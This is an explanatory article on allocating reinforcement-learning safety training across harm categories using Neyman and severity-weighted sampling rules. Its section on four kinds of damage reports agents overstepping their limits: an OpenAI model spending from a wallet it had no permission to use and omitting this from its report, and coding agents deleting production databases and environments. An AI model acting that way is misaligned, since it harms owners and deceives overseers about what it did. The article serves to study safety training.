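# Optimal Allocation for Reinforcement-Learning Environment Mixes: Neyman and Cost-Weighted Rules Applied to Harm Categories

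## Training environments, harm categories and the allocation problem

In stratified sampling, a statistician divides a population into non-overlapping groups, called strata, and takes a separate sample from each. The budget limits the total number of interviews, so the statistician has to decide how many each stratum gets. Jerzy Neyman published the best-known rule in 1934. It gives a stratum more interviews the larger it is and the more its members differ from one another. A common refinement gives fewer interviews to strata where interviewing is expensive.

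An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run code, edit files, send email or spend money on someone's behalf. One way to make an agent safer is to train it in simulated settings where it could do harm and reward it when it doesn't. But an agent that has learned not to email passwords to strangers may still delete a database, so developers have to decide how much of a fixed training budget to spend on each kind of harm. Neyman's formula seems well suited to this decision, though no known training run uses it to set its mix of harms.

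### How an agent learns from its attempts

The training method is reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts tasks and is adjusted based on its scores. An environment is the simulated setting the agent acts in, along with the tools for operating it. For an agent that keeps a small company's books, the setting might be a mock email account, a folder of invoices and a pretend bank portal. A task is one instruction inside that environment, such as "pay the invoices due this week", together with a grader. The grader, usually a program or a second language model working from a rubric, scores what the agent did. A rollout is one complete attempt at the task, from the instruction to the agent's last message.

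After each batch of rollouts, the training software changes the model's parameters slightly, so that the actions in high-scoring rollouts become more probable and those in low-scoring ones less so. The direction of that change is the gradient. The software can only estimate it from the rollouts it has, so a different batch would have given a somewhat different direction. The updated model then produces a new batch of rollouts, and this repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps.

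Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment startups for the research group Epoch AI. The environments they describe include copies of Airbnb's website and of Excel. Such a copy can hold hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often holds just one. They also warn that people in the field use "environment" and "task" loosely.

Safety training can use the same methods, and it can change behaviour a good deal, at least on benchmarks. Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, trained three open models on synthetic tasks in which the agent might do harm. Their graders checked, for instance, whether the agent had called a forbidden tool or passed a password as an input. For Qwen3-8B, the average risk score over four safety benchmarks fell from 52.7% to 15.9%, while accuracy at ordinary tool use fell from 83.7% to 79.5%. The risk score of a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash,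 fell much less, from 37.1% to 28.2%.

### GRPO in eight rollouts

Loye and colleagues turned scores into updates with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Earlier methods usually trained a second model, often about as large as the agent, to predict the expected score, and compared the actual score with that prediction. GRPO instead has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares each rollout's score with the group's average.

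Suppose the task is to free up disk space on a server, and the model attempts it eight times. In six rollouts it asks before deleting anything. In the other two it wipes a folder that the user needed. The grader gives 1 for a safe rollout and 0 for an unsafe one, so the group's mean is 0.75 and its standard deviation, the spread of the scores, is about 0.43. GRPO then computes an "advantage" for each rollout:

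advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Each safe rollout gets (1 − 0.75)/0.43, or about +0.58, and each unsafe one gets (0 − 0.75)/0.43, or about −1.73. The update therefore pushes the model towards what it did in the six safe rollouts and, per rollout, three times as hard away from what it did in the two unsafe ones.

Now suppose all eight rollouts are safe. Every score equals the mean of 1, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, and *ExTra* (2026) describes the convention for that case, which is for the software to set every advantage to zero. The reward then contributes nothing to the gradient, and the parameters can change only through a separate penalty that some developers add for drifting too far from a reference model.

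The same happens if all eight rollouts are unsafe, which is more awkward because these are the tasks the model most needs to improve on. GRPO gets no training signal from them, since no rollout scored better than the rest. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) uses the term "zero-variance prompts" for tasks whose rollouts all get the same score, whether safe or unsafe.

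Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with scores of 0 and 1, a group's update has two factors: the contrast between what the model did in its successes and in its failures, and the standard deviation of the group's scores. The standard deviation is √(k(G−k))/G, where G is the number of rollouts and k the number of successes. For eight rollouts, it falls from 0.50 when the group splits evenly to 0.43 at six to two, 0.33 at seven to one and zero when the group is unanimous.

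Bay and Yearick call a group of G attempts silent if all of them fail or all succeed. The chance of this is p^G + (1−p)^G, where p can be either the failure rate or the success rate. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured solve rates, they find that 44% of groups of eight are silent. The share could easily be higher for safety tasks, where failures may be rare. Fewer than 1% of groups of eight are silent if the model acts unsafely half the time, but 43% are silent at a failure rate of 10%, and 85% at 2%. These figures apply when every task in the category is equally risky. If the failures cluster in a few tasks, the silent share is higher.

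Developers have ways around this. *DAPO* (2025), from a team at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes sampling repeatedly and discarding unanimous groups until the batch is full of mixed ones. Adding that filter, the last of several changes, raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 42 to 50. Finer grading also helps. The graders in RUBAS give partial credit, so two rollouts that are both broadly safe can still score differently.

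### Four kinds of damage

A harm category is a class of damage that an agent can do. Published lists divide these harms differently. Loye and colleagues use ten categories, ranging from data privacy to disinformation, while *Owner-Harm* (2026) uses eight that cover only damage to the agent's owner. Four examples, all with real or reported cases, are enough to show what allocation has to deal with.

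The first harm is unauthorised payments, which *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) files under financial and economic harm. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* describes how Sebastian Heyneman, a startup founder, told an agent to get him a speaking slot at Davos. The agent got him one for $30,000, which he couldn't afford. According to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*, an internal OpenAI model needed test cryptocurrency during a training task in June 2026, found a funded wallet using publicly known recovery phrases, and spent from it. The coins had no monetary value, but the model had no permission to spend them and left their origin out of its final report.

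The second kind of harm is leaks of private data, which include personal details that reach the wrong person and the passwords and access keys that *AgentHazard* (2026) counts under data exfiltration. Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* reports that in September 2026 Meta's Muse agent accepted a $600 offer for a reviewer's keyboard and gave the buyer the reviewer's pickup address. The reviewer later realised that he had set the agent's permission to "Always", so whoever writes a grader for such a task has to decide whether that rollout was a failure.

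Another harm category is destructive actions on files and databases. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes how Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the software company PocketOS's entire production database and its backups in April 2026 with a single call to the company's cloud provider. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected reports of agents harming users' files and found deletion in 39% of them. Of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover the files, 40% involved permanent loss.

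The last kind is damage to production infrastructure, meaning the live systems that customers depend on. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays a Financial Times report that engineers at Amazon's cloud division let the company's Kiro agent make changes in December 2025. The agent reportedly deleted and rebuilt an environment, and a customer-facing system went down for 13 hours. Amazon blames "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that the company's statement neither confirmed nor denied the deletion.

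These cases do not divide neatly into categories. The PocketOS deletion was a destructive database action, but it also damaged production infrastructure, since some car rental firms could not find the records of customers who had arrived to pick up cars. *Owner-Harm* gives each incident a primary label but allows it to span several categories. In a stratified survey, however, each person belongs to exactly one stratum, so anyone who treats harm categories as strata has to give each task a single label and keep it.

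A failure's harm category also doesn't determine its severity. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) treats category and severity as separate dimensions, since a privacy failure can be a draft that the user can still withdraw or a disclosure that nobody can undo.

### What a developer actually allocates

Allocating training to a category such as payments involves three decisions. A developer first decides how many environments and tasks to build for each category, then how often to draw each category's tasks during training, which sets the training mix. The number of rollouts the model makes each time a task is drawn must also be set. Building costs money once, up front, while every rollout uses computing time.

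Loye and colleagues report all of these quantities for one run. They built 82 environments with 2,353 tasks and made three passes through the full set, with eight rollouts per task on each pass, for a total of 56,472 rollouts. Because they drew every task equally often and gave each the same number of rollouts, a category's share of the training matched its share of the tasks. The number of tasks, how often each is drawn and the rollouts it gets can also be set separately, so the two shares can differ.

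Suppose a team has built 100 payment tasks and 400 file-deletion tasks. If it draws each payment task four times as often as each deletion task, the two categories get equal shares of the training mix. If it then gives payment tasks 16 rollouts each and deletion tasks 8, payments take two thirds of all the rollouts. The ratio of payments to deletions is then one to four in tasks built, one to one in tasks drawn, and two to one in rollouts, and any of these could fairly describe how the team divided its effort. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers only the last choice, how many rollouts to give each task in a batch that has already been drawn.

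None of the three ratios gives a category's share of the learning, either. *EP-GRPO* (2026) cites earlier work in which the rate of silent groups varied drastically between the kinds of task in a single training run. Suppose two categories have equal draws and eight rollouts per task, and the model fails half the time in the first and 2% of the time in the second. By the formula for silent groups, about 87% of the groups with any learning signal will come from the first category.

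### The survey problem and its counterpart

A transport ministry, for example, might have money for 1,000 interviews to estimate the country's average commute time. The country has a large city, some suburbs and many villages. Nearly everyone in the villages works ten minutes from home, so a handful of interviews is enough to estimate the village average precisely. Commutes in the city range from zero to two hours, so a handful of interviews there would leave the average very uncertain. The ministry knows how many people live in each place, so it can weight the three averages correctly however it splits the interviews. But the split affects how far the final estimate is likely to be from the true average.

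The classical solution, as *TS-Neyman* (2026) states it, is to sample each stratum in proportion to its size times its standard deviation, which minimizes the variance of the estimate for a fixed number of interviews. *TS-Neyman* adds that the same mathematical problem arises in evaluating and auditing machine-learning systems. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) applied the rule to evaluation by using a small model to predict which benchmark questions a larger model would be uncertain about, and dividing the budget for checking answers accordingly. The average squared error of the resulting estimate was 83.7% of that from uniform random sampling, compared with 91.4% when the budget was split by group size alone. This gain is modest, and it comes from a setting close to Neyman's own, since the model doesn't change while its performance is being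 estimated.

To carry the rule over to training, each survey term needs a counterpart.

| Survey | Agent training |
|---|---|
| Population | All the tasks the agent will meet in real use |
| Stratum | Harm category |
| Stratum's share of the population | Category share, W: the fraction of real use that falls in the category |
| One interview | One task built, one draw of a task, or one rollout |
| The answer | The grader's verdict, safe or unsafe |
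| Stratum average | Failure rate, p: the probability that the model acts unsafely on a task from the category |
| Spread of answers in a stratum | Standard deviation, S = √(p(1−p)) |
| Cost of an interview | Cost of a task or a rollout |
| Aim: a precise estimate of the population average | Aim: an agent that rarely does damage |

Much of this correspondence looks natural. The formula for S also governs the size of a GRPO update, except that S uses the true failure rate and GRPO uses the rate in one group of rollouts. In both settings, a group whose members all agree deserves little further sampling. The match is less clear for the interview, which has three possible counterparts, one for each of the developer's choices. The goals in the last row also differ, since the ministry wants to estimate a number and the developer wants to change one. Does Neyman's rule still give the best division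 when training takes the place of interviews?

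## Proportional, equal and Neyman allocation, derived and worked through

Neyman's rule addresses a measurement problem, so it is easiest to understand when a developer only wants to measure. Suppose a company has finished training an agent and wants to know how often it does damage. The company can grade n tasks in total and must decide how many to draw from each harm category. It draws the tasks at random within each category, has the agent attempt each one once, and records whether the agent acted safely.

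The agent in this example is invented, and so are all its figures:

| Harm category | Category share, W | Failure rate, p | Standard deviation, S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised payments | 60% | 10% | 0.300 |
| Leaks of private data | 30% | 5% | 0.218 |
| Destructive actions | 9% | 20% | 0.400 |
| Damage to infrastructure | 1% | 2% | 0.140 |

The last column follows from the one before it, since S = √(p(1−p)). Weighting the four failure rates by their shares gives an overall failure rate of 9.32%, which is the number the company is trying to estimate.

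### The variance of a stratified average

The company multiplies the fraction of graded tasks that went wrong in each category by that category's W, then adds up the four results. If 66 of 600 payment tasks go wrong, for example, the estimated failure rate for payments is 11%, which adds 6.6 percentage points to the overall estimate.

Another random draw of tasks would have given a somewhat different answer. The variance, V, is the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth over all the draws the company might have made. For a single category with m tasks it is S²/m, so doubling the tasks halves it. Multiplying the category's estimate by W multiplies its variance by W². If the draws in different categories are independent, the variances simply add up:

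V = Σ W²S²/m

Here Σ means a sum over the categories, each with its own W, S and m. Cochran (1977), in *Sampling Techniques*, proves this formula assuming the sample is a negligible fraction of each stratum. That assumption is reasonable when a category covers every payment or file operation the agent will ever handle.

Each category's contribution to the variance is proportional to the square of its share, W. The payments share is 60 times the infrastructure share, so with equal S and equal m, payments would contribute 3,600 times as much.

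### Deriving the rule

The company can choose each m, but together they must add up to n. Lagrange's method deals with such a constraint by multiplying it by an unknown number, λ, and adding it to the quantity to be minimized:

L = Σ W²S²/m + λ(Σ m − n)

At the best split, the derivative of L with respect to each m is zero:

−W²S²/m² + λ = 0

Solving for m gives m = WS/√λ. Because λ is the same number for every category, each category's tasks must be proportional to its W times its S. The budget then fixes λ. The m's add up to n, so 1/√λ = n/Σ WS, and therefore

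m = n × WS/Σ WS

This is Neyman's rule. Putting it back into the variance formula gives the smallest variance that any split can achieve:

V = (Σ WS)²/n

Kadane (2005), in *Optimal Dynamic Sample Allocation Among Strata*, uses a Lagrange multiplier to derive a version of the rule that also allows for unit costs.

A zero derivative could in principle mark a maximum. Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, took a route that rules this out and needs no calculus. He rearranged the variance so that the split affects only one term. For large populations his rearrangement reduces to

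Σ W²S²/m = (Σ WS)²/n + Σ m(WS/m − Σ WS/n)²

The last term is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative, and it is zero only when m is proportional to WS.

The multiplier λ is roughly how much one more task would reduce the variance. At the best split, this reduction is the same in every category. At a proportional split of 1,000 tasks, one more destructive-action task would reduce the variance eight or nine times as much as one more infrastructure task, so the company can lower the variance by moving some tasks from infrastructure to destructive actions.

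The formula rarely gives whole numbers, but a simple procedure does. *TS-Neyman* shows that adding one task to a category that already has m tasks reduces the variance by exactly W²S²/(m(m+1)). Starting with one task per category and adding each new task where this reduction is largest gives the best whole-number split at every budget along the way. The same procedure, known as the Huntington–Hill method, divides the seats of the US House of Representatives among the states.

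### Tschuprow, Neyman and the Polish workers

Neyman presented his paper to the Royal Statistical Society in June 1934. It grew out of a survey of the Polish working class, on which he had advised an institute in Warsaw. The institute divided Poland into 113 strata containing 123,383 small districts, and sampled 1,621 of them. Workers were numerous in some parts of the country and almost absent in others, so the standard deviations differed widely between strata. The institute used a preliminary sample of 235 districts to estimate how variable each stratum was. The established advice, from the British statistician Arthur Bowley, was to sample each stratum in proportion to its size.

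The Russian statistician Alexander Tschuprow had published the same rule in 1923. The survey-methods review *Sample survey theory and methods* reports that Tschuprow's paper came to light only after Neyman's had appeared. Fienberg and Tanur (1995), in *Reconsidering Neyman on Experimentation and Sampling*, are less sure that Neyman was unaware of it. By 1934 he knew the literature well, and they call an oversight "the kind interpretation" of his failure to cite Tschuprow. In 1927 the statisticians Greenwood and Isserlis had already accused him in print of ignoring Tschuprow's work on a related problem. Isserlis also took part in the discussion of the 1934 paper but didn't notice the new omission. Fienberg and Tanur suspect that he was preoccupied with understanding confidence intervals, which the same paper introduced.

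Tschuprow may not have been the first either. Kadane lists forerunners going back to Gram in 1883. Some survey statisticians now use both names, and *Optimality of the recursive Neyman allocation* (2021) uses the term "Tchuprov-Neyman allocation". To explain why Neyman's version spread, Fienberg and Tanur point out that Tschuprow's papers were abstract and far removed from any real survey, whereas Neyman gave practitioners a procedure they could follow.

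### Three ways to split 1,000 tasks

For the invented agent, WS is 0.1800 for payments, 0.0654 for leaks, 0.0360 for destructive actions and 0.0014 for infrastructure, which add up to 0.2828. Dividing each figure by this sum gives the Neyman percentages. The table compares them with a proportional split and an equal one.

| | Proportional | Equal | Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 60% | 25% | 63.7% |
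| Leaks | 30% | 25% | 23.1% |
| Destructive actions | 9% | 25% | 12.7% |
| Infrastructure | 1% | 25% | 0.5% |
| Variance of the overall estimate | 0.0828/n | 0.152/n | 0.0800/n |
| Standard error with 1,000 tasks | 0.91 points | 1.23 points | 0.89 points |

The standard error is the square root of the variance, and is roughly how far the estimate typically is from the truth. Neyman's rule reduces the variance by about 3.5% compared with proportional allocation. A company that used the proportional split could match Neyman's precision by grading 1,036 tasks instead of 1,000, and few developers would go to much trouble to avoid grading 36 more tasks.

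Equal allocation is far worse and would need about 1,900 tasks. It takes tasks from payments, which make up most of what the agent does, and payments then account for 85% of the variance. The textbook chapter *Stratification* explains that equal allocation secures a minimum precision in every stratum but does poorly for the national figure, especially when the strata differ in spread.

The same ordering appears with a real model. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to a multiple-choice benchmark, using the model's stated confidence to form the strata. With 200 answers checked, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points under equal allocation, 2.46 under proportional and 2.41 under Neyman. Squaring the last two figures shows that the variance was about 4% lower under Neyman than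 under proportional allocation, close to the reduction in the invented example. The Neyman allocation used the true standard deviations, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

But equal allocation is sometimes a good choice. Cochran estimates the total 1930 population of 64 American cities from a sample of 24, with the 16 largest cities in one stratum and the other 48 in another. A proportional sample takes 6 large cities and 18 small ones, and has a standard error of 1.37 million people. Taking 12 from each stratum reduces it to 1.04 million. There are a third as many large cities as small ones, but their populations vary more, with an S about three times as large. These two differences nearly cancel, so Neyman's rule gives 12.2 large cities and 11.8 small ones. The equal split does better than the proportional one here only because it happens to be close to this optimum.

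Infrastructure is the rarest category in the table, and Neyman's rule gives it half its proportional share, or five tasks in a thousand. A category gets more than its proportional share only if its S is above the weighted average, which is 0.283 here. Infrastructure has an S of 0.14 because the agent rarely fails there, so it takes few tasks to measure, like the villages in the commuting survey. Destructive actions, with an S of 0.40, get 1.4 times their proportional share.

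With a failure rate of 2%, there is a 90% chance that all five infrastructure tasks go well and the company estimates a failure rate of zero. This hardly affects the overall average, which would move by only a tenth of a percentage point even if the infrastructure estimate were wrong by ten points. But it matters a great deal to anyone worried about the agent taking down a live system. The calculation so far gives that failure the same weight as a mistaken payment, and severity weights are the usual way to change this.

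### Why the gain is usually small

Most of the benefit of sampling by category comes from avoiding a bad split, and proportional allocation already does that. Subtracting Neyman's variance from the proportional one leaves

(1/n) × Σ W(S − S̄)²

where S̄ is the weighted average of the standard deviations, Σ WS. So the gain depends on how much the categories differ in S, and differences in failure rate matter only through their effect on S. *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) quotes a theorem on this difference from a textbook by Rice, along with one that compares proportional allocation with drawing tasks at random and ignoring the categories. Ignoring the categories would give the invented agent's estimate a variance of 0.0845/n, only 2% above the proportional figure.

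In the example, the failure rates differ by a factor of ten, but the standard deviations differ by a factor of less than three. S changes slowly because it contains a square root and because p(1−p) is nearly flat around its peak at 50%. Raising the failure rate from 30% to 50% raises S only from 0.46 to 0.50. The categories with the most extreme values, destructive actions and infrastructure, make up only a tenth of the agent's use. Payments and leaks account for most of the sum, and their standard deviations are fairly close.

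The gain from Neyman allocation also has a limit that doesn't depend on the category shares. If every S lies between a and b, Neyman's variance is at least 4ab/(a+b)² times the proportional variance. The next table applies this bound to agents whose riskiest category has a failure rate of 50%.

| Failure rate in the safest category | Its S | Largest possible reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.30 | 6% |
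| 5% | 0.22 | 15% |
| 1% | 0.10 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 78% |

A developer whose agent fails between 10% and 50% of the time in every category can therefore ignore Neyman's rule and lose little precision. The rule helps much more when an agent is very safe in most of its work and unreliable in a small part of it. Suppose training had reduced the invented agent's failure rate to 0.1% for both payments and leaks, while destructive actions stayed at 20% and infrastructure at 2%. A proportional sample would then put 90% of its tasks in categories where the agent almost never fails. Neyman's rule would give 55% of the tasks to destructive actions, though they make up only 9% of use, and the variance would be 72% lower than with the proportional sample.

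Results from model evaluation fit this pattern. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) compared proportional and Neyman allocation on image classifiers. On a dataset of car photographs, Neyman allocation did much better, because proportional allocation sampled too many images that the model nearly always got right. On another dataset, the strata had similar standard deviations, so the two rules gave similar splits. *TS-Neyman*, an adaptive method that estimates the standard deviations as it samples, reduced the squared error by roughly 7–14% compared with equal allocation on a set of online comments. Each stratum there held a fifth of the data, so equal and proportional allocation were nearly the same.

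Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026), in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, studied a related problem, in which a language model scores a large set of texts and people check a sample of the scores. Their version of Neyman's rule uses the spread of the model's scoring errors, so people check more texts in the strata where those errors vary most. Sampling by stratum consistently improved precision when the errors were biased in a structured way or varied more for some texts than for others.

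### What the derivation takes for granted

The derivation assumes that the categories are fixed, that every task belongs to exactly one of them, and that the shares W are known. An error in the shares is worse than a poor split, because it biases the estimate. If payments turn out to be 40% of real use rather than 60%, the company's overall figure will be off no matter how many tasks it grades. For an agent that nobody has used yet, the shares have to be forecast.

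The rule also assumes that S is known. Jourdain and Etoré (2014), in *Adaptive optimal allocation in stratified sampling methods*, note that someone who doesn't know the averages generally doesn't know the variances either. The problem is even clearer with safe-or-unsafe outcomes, because S is computed from p, the number the company is trying to find.

A rough guess is often good enough. Kadane cites Cochran's finding that the optimum is quite flat, so small departures from the best split barely change the variance. In the invented example, moving halfway from the proportional split to Neyman's achieves three quarters of the gain. *Optimizing a mixed allocation* studies compromises of this kind.

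A bad guess at a failure rate can make Neyman allocation less precise than proportional allocation. Suppose the company believes that the agent fails on 1% of payment tasks when the true figure is 10%. It would then give payments only 37% of the sample, and the variance would be 27% higher than under the proportional split. Neyman warned of this in 1934. He thought Bowley's proportional rule "just the best that one could advise" when a statistician couldn't say in advance which characteristics a survey would study. Choi and colleagues give another argument for proportional allocation. It minimises a standard worst-case bound on the error that holds whatever the standard deviations are.

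S must also stay fixed while the company collects its sample. This is easy to arrange in an evaluation, where the agent's parameters don't change, but training changes the parameters, and S can change with them.

Another assumption is that the draws are independent, both within and between categories. One rollout on each of 1,000 randomly drawn tasks satisfies this. Eight rollouts on each of 125 tasks also make 1,000 rollouts, but they may contain much less information. In the extreme case, where the agent always fails on some tasks and never fails on the others, the seven repeats of each task add nothing, and the effective sample size is 125. Neyman similarly argued that 3,000 small districts make a much safer sample than 30 large ones. Results can also be dependent when different tasks share an environment. If 30 payment tasks all use one mock bank portal with a misleading confirm button,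 the agent may fail on all 30 for that one reason.

The derivation also assumes every task costs the same, so a task that needs a full copy of a cloud system counts the same as one that needs a mock inbox.

Finally, Neyman's rule is designed for estimating only the overall failure rate. If a company also wants to know the failure rate in a particular category, Cochran advises treating that category as a population in its own right. To estimate the infrastructure failure rate with a standard error of one percentage point, the company would need about 196 infrastructure tasks, but Neyman's rule allocates only five out of a thousand to that category.

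## Rare and severe harms: changing what the rule aims at

Neyman's rule gives infrastructure damage 0.5% of the invented company's tasks, which is the right share for estimating the average failure rate over all use. But someone who finds that share absurdly small is probably worried about how much damage failures cause, which a failure rate doesn't measure. The remedy is to choose a target that accounts for damage and derive the split again.

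In *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, Hait (2026) distinguishes the target weights, which define the quantity to estimate, from the sampling policy, which determines where the data come from. Target weights can be shares of real use, but they can also express policy priorities.

The number of failures can fall while the harm rises. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* grades attacked agents' actions on seven levels, according to whether the agent could undo the action, whether it reached another party and whether it expanded anyone's access. One defence reduced the rate of successful attacks on GPT-4o mini from 48% to 40%, but the number of episodes at the two worst levels rose from one to three. That is too few episodes to establish a trend, but a company that looked only at the success rate would have missed them.

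### Counting damage instead of failures

A severity weight, v, measures how bad one failure in a category is compared with one in a reference category. Suppose the company sets v at 1 for a mistaken payment, 3 for a leak, 10 for a destructive action and 1,000 for damage to infrastructure. The expected damage per task, Σ Wvp, is then equivalent to 0.485 mistaken payments. Infrastructure failures make up about one in 470 of all failures but account for 41% of the expected damage.

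Since v multiplies W wherever W appears in the variance, the derivation goes through as before, with Wv in place of W:

m = n × WvS/Σ WvS

| | Neyman, every v = 1 | Infrastructure v = 1,000 | Infrastructure v = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments (v = 1) | 63.7% | 8.4% | 20.5% |
| Leaks (v = 3) | 23.1% | 9.2% | 22.4% |
| Destructive actions (v = 10) | 12.7% | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| Infrastructure | 0.5% | 65.5% | 16.0% |

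Changing what the rule aims at matters far more than choosing between proportional and Neyman allocation, which changed the variance by 3.5%. With 1,000 tasks and the original Neyman split, the estimate of expected damage would have a standard error of 0.63, which is larger than the expected damage itself (0.485). The severity-weighted split reduces that standard error to 0.07, but raises the standard error of the ordinary failure rate from 0.89 to 2.1 percentage points.

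The last column depends heavily on the choice of weights. Reducing a single weight from 1,000 to 100 cuts infrastructure's share of the sample from about two thirds to less than a sixth, and statistics cannot determine which weight is right.

### Who sets the weight

Most published severity scales for AI agents can't supply a numerical measure of severity because they only rank failures. On the scale in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, level 6 is worse than level 3, but not twice as bad in any defined sense. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates failures by the scope of the harm, whether it is reversible, how autonomously the agent was acting and whether anyone could have detected the problem in time, but it labels these ratings as illustrative judgements, not validated risk scores.

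Harms are fairly easy to rank by severity. *CAPSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for robots and other embodied agents, had two language models score hazards from 1 to 10, and the models ordered them almost identically. People agreed with that order in 93.3% of 30 pairs. But every pair came from two different severity levels, and agreement on which hazard is worse doesn't show how much worse it is. A scale from 1 to 10 also can't express a ratio of 1,000. If the company used scores of 1, 4, 7 and 10 as its severity weights, infrastructure would get 2% of the tasks.

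Canada's police-reported Crime Severity Index uses numerical weights. The weight for an offence is the share of convictions that lead to jail multiplied by the average sentence in days (Moreau, *Understanding and using the police-reported Crime Severity Index*). A murder counts about 280 times as much as a property theft. Statistics Canada's original weights ran from 7 for possessing cannabis to 7,042 for murder, so a range of 1,000 to 1 isn't outlandish. The statisticians can defend these numbers because they are based on thousands of court decisions. An AI company might base its weights on refunds, repair bills and hours of downtime, but it would have the fewest such records for the rare disasters whose weights matter most.

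Legal thresholds are another possible anchor. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper describes a threshold for major AI-enabled terrorism that he and his colleagues took from definitions in frontier AI laws: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, gives more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage as examples of catastrophic harm. If each pair is read as an exchange rate, which nobody intended, the first equates a death or serious injury with $20 million and the second equates a death with $100,000, a 200-fold difference.

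The experts in the MIT survey also judged that AI users and the public are the most vulnerable to AI risks, while developers and governments are the most responsible for addressing them. A developer that picks its own severity weights is therefore deciding how much other people's losses count. The weights would be more credible if customers or a regulator had a say in them, and if the company published them before it saw the results.

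The company can choose a decent split without knowing the weight exactly. If it plans for an infrastructure weight of 100 and the right one is 1,000, the variance is 2.8 times the lowest achievable. If it plans for 1,000 and the right weight is 100, the variance is 2.1 times the lowest. Planning for a weight of 300 puts 36% of the tasks in infrastructure, and the variance is then 37% above the lowest if the right weight is 1,000 and 18% above if it is 100. The damage estimate itself is more sensitive to the weight. It is 0.485 with one weight and 0.305 with the other, however the company samples.

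A company that distrusts fine distinctions in severity can count only failures at or above a threshold. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) scores runs from 0 to 5, and its main measure is the percentage that score 3 or more, partly because the models acting as judges use the scale somewhat differently. The drawback is that a failure that just meets the threshold counts as much as a disaster.

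A single weight per category also ignores variation in severity within the category. Suppose nine in ten infrastructure failures are minor outages weighted 100 and the tenth is a disaster weighted 9,100. The average weight is still 1,000, but the standard deviation of the damage per task rises from 140 to about 407, which raises the optimal share for infrastructure from 65.5% to 85%. When a few failures do most of the damage, S should be the standard deviation of the damage itself, because √(p(1−p)) times an average weight understates it.

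### Equal relative precision

The company could avoid severity weights by asking for the same relative precision in every category. An error of one percentage point hardly matters for destructive actions, where the failure rate is 20%, but it is half of the 2% rate for infrastructure. Relative precision is the standard error divided by the failure rate:

√(p(1−p)/m)/p = √((1−p)/(pm))

For relative precision to be the same in every category, m must be proportional to (1−p)/p. That ratio is the square of the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. *A representative sampling plan for auditing health insurance claims* (2007) derives the same rule for auditors who want equal relative precision across types of claim.

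The ratios are 9 for payments, 19 for leaks, 4 for destructive actions and 49 for infrastructure, so the categories get 11%, 23%, 5% and 60% of the tasks. With 1,000 tasks, the standard error of each estimated failure rate is about 28% of the rate itself. The infrastructure estimate would typically be off by 0.6 percentage points, compared with 6.3 points if the category had only five tasks.

This rule uses neither W nor v, so the company doesn't have to agree on severity, but the rule can produce strange splits. Destructive actions lose most of their tasks because the agent fails at them often, and a high failure rate is easy to measure in relative terms. Training methods that concentrate on the worst-performing group do the reverse and give more tasks to categories where the agent fails often. If infrastructure's failure rate fell to 0.1%, its share of the sample would rise to 97%, even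 if an infrastructure failure were no worse than a mistaken payment.

The split also depends on whether the company counts failures or successes. Equal relative precision for the success rates makes m proportional to p/(1−p). Destructive actions would then get 58% of the tasks and infrastructure 5%, even though success and failure rates describe the same data. Aiming for equal relative precision therefore reflects a choice of priorities. Applied to failure rates, it makes sense for a company that cares as much about whether one rate is 2% or 4% as about whether another is 20% or 40%.

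### Power allocation and minimum quotas

National statistical offices have a version of this problem, because they need good figures for the whole country and usable ones for its smallest regions. The survey statistician Michael Bankier proposed a compromise in 1988, now called power allocation. *Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation* gives the formula, which multiplies a region's coefficient of variation by its size raised to a power q. In the notation used here, with X for size:

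m is proportional to X^q × S/p

If X is Wp, the number of failures a category produces, then q = 1 gives Neyman's rule. Setting q = 0 removes the effect of size and gives infrastructure 43%. That is less than under equal relative precision, because the rule then minimizes the sum of the squared relative errors instead of making them equal. At q = 1/2, infrastructure gets 6%.

X can measure importance as well as size. If the company uses Wvp as X and sets q = 1/2, changing infrastructure's severity weight from 100 to 1,000 raises its share from 28% to 56%, a much smaller swing than from 16% to 65.5%. The company still has to choose q, which Bankier suggested basing on perceived priorities.

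A simpler form drops the coefficient of variation and makes m proportional to W^q, so q = 0 gives equal allocation and q = 1 gives proportional allocation. Molefe and Clark (2015), in *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation*, tested it on Switzerland's 26 cantons, whose populations range from 15,000 to 1.23 million. A proportional sample of 10,000 people would include about 21 from the smallest canton. With the best choice of q, power allocation did almost as well as a full numerical optimization.

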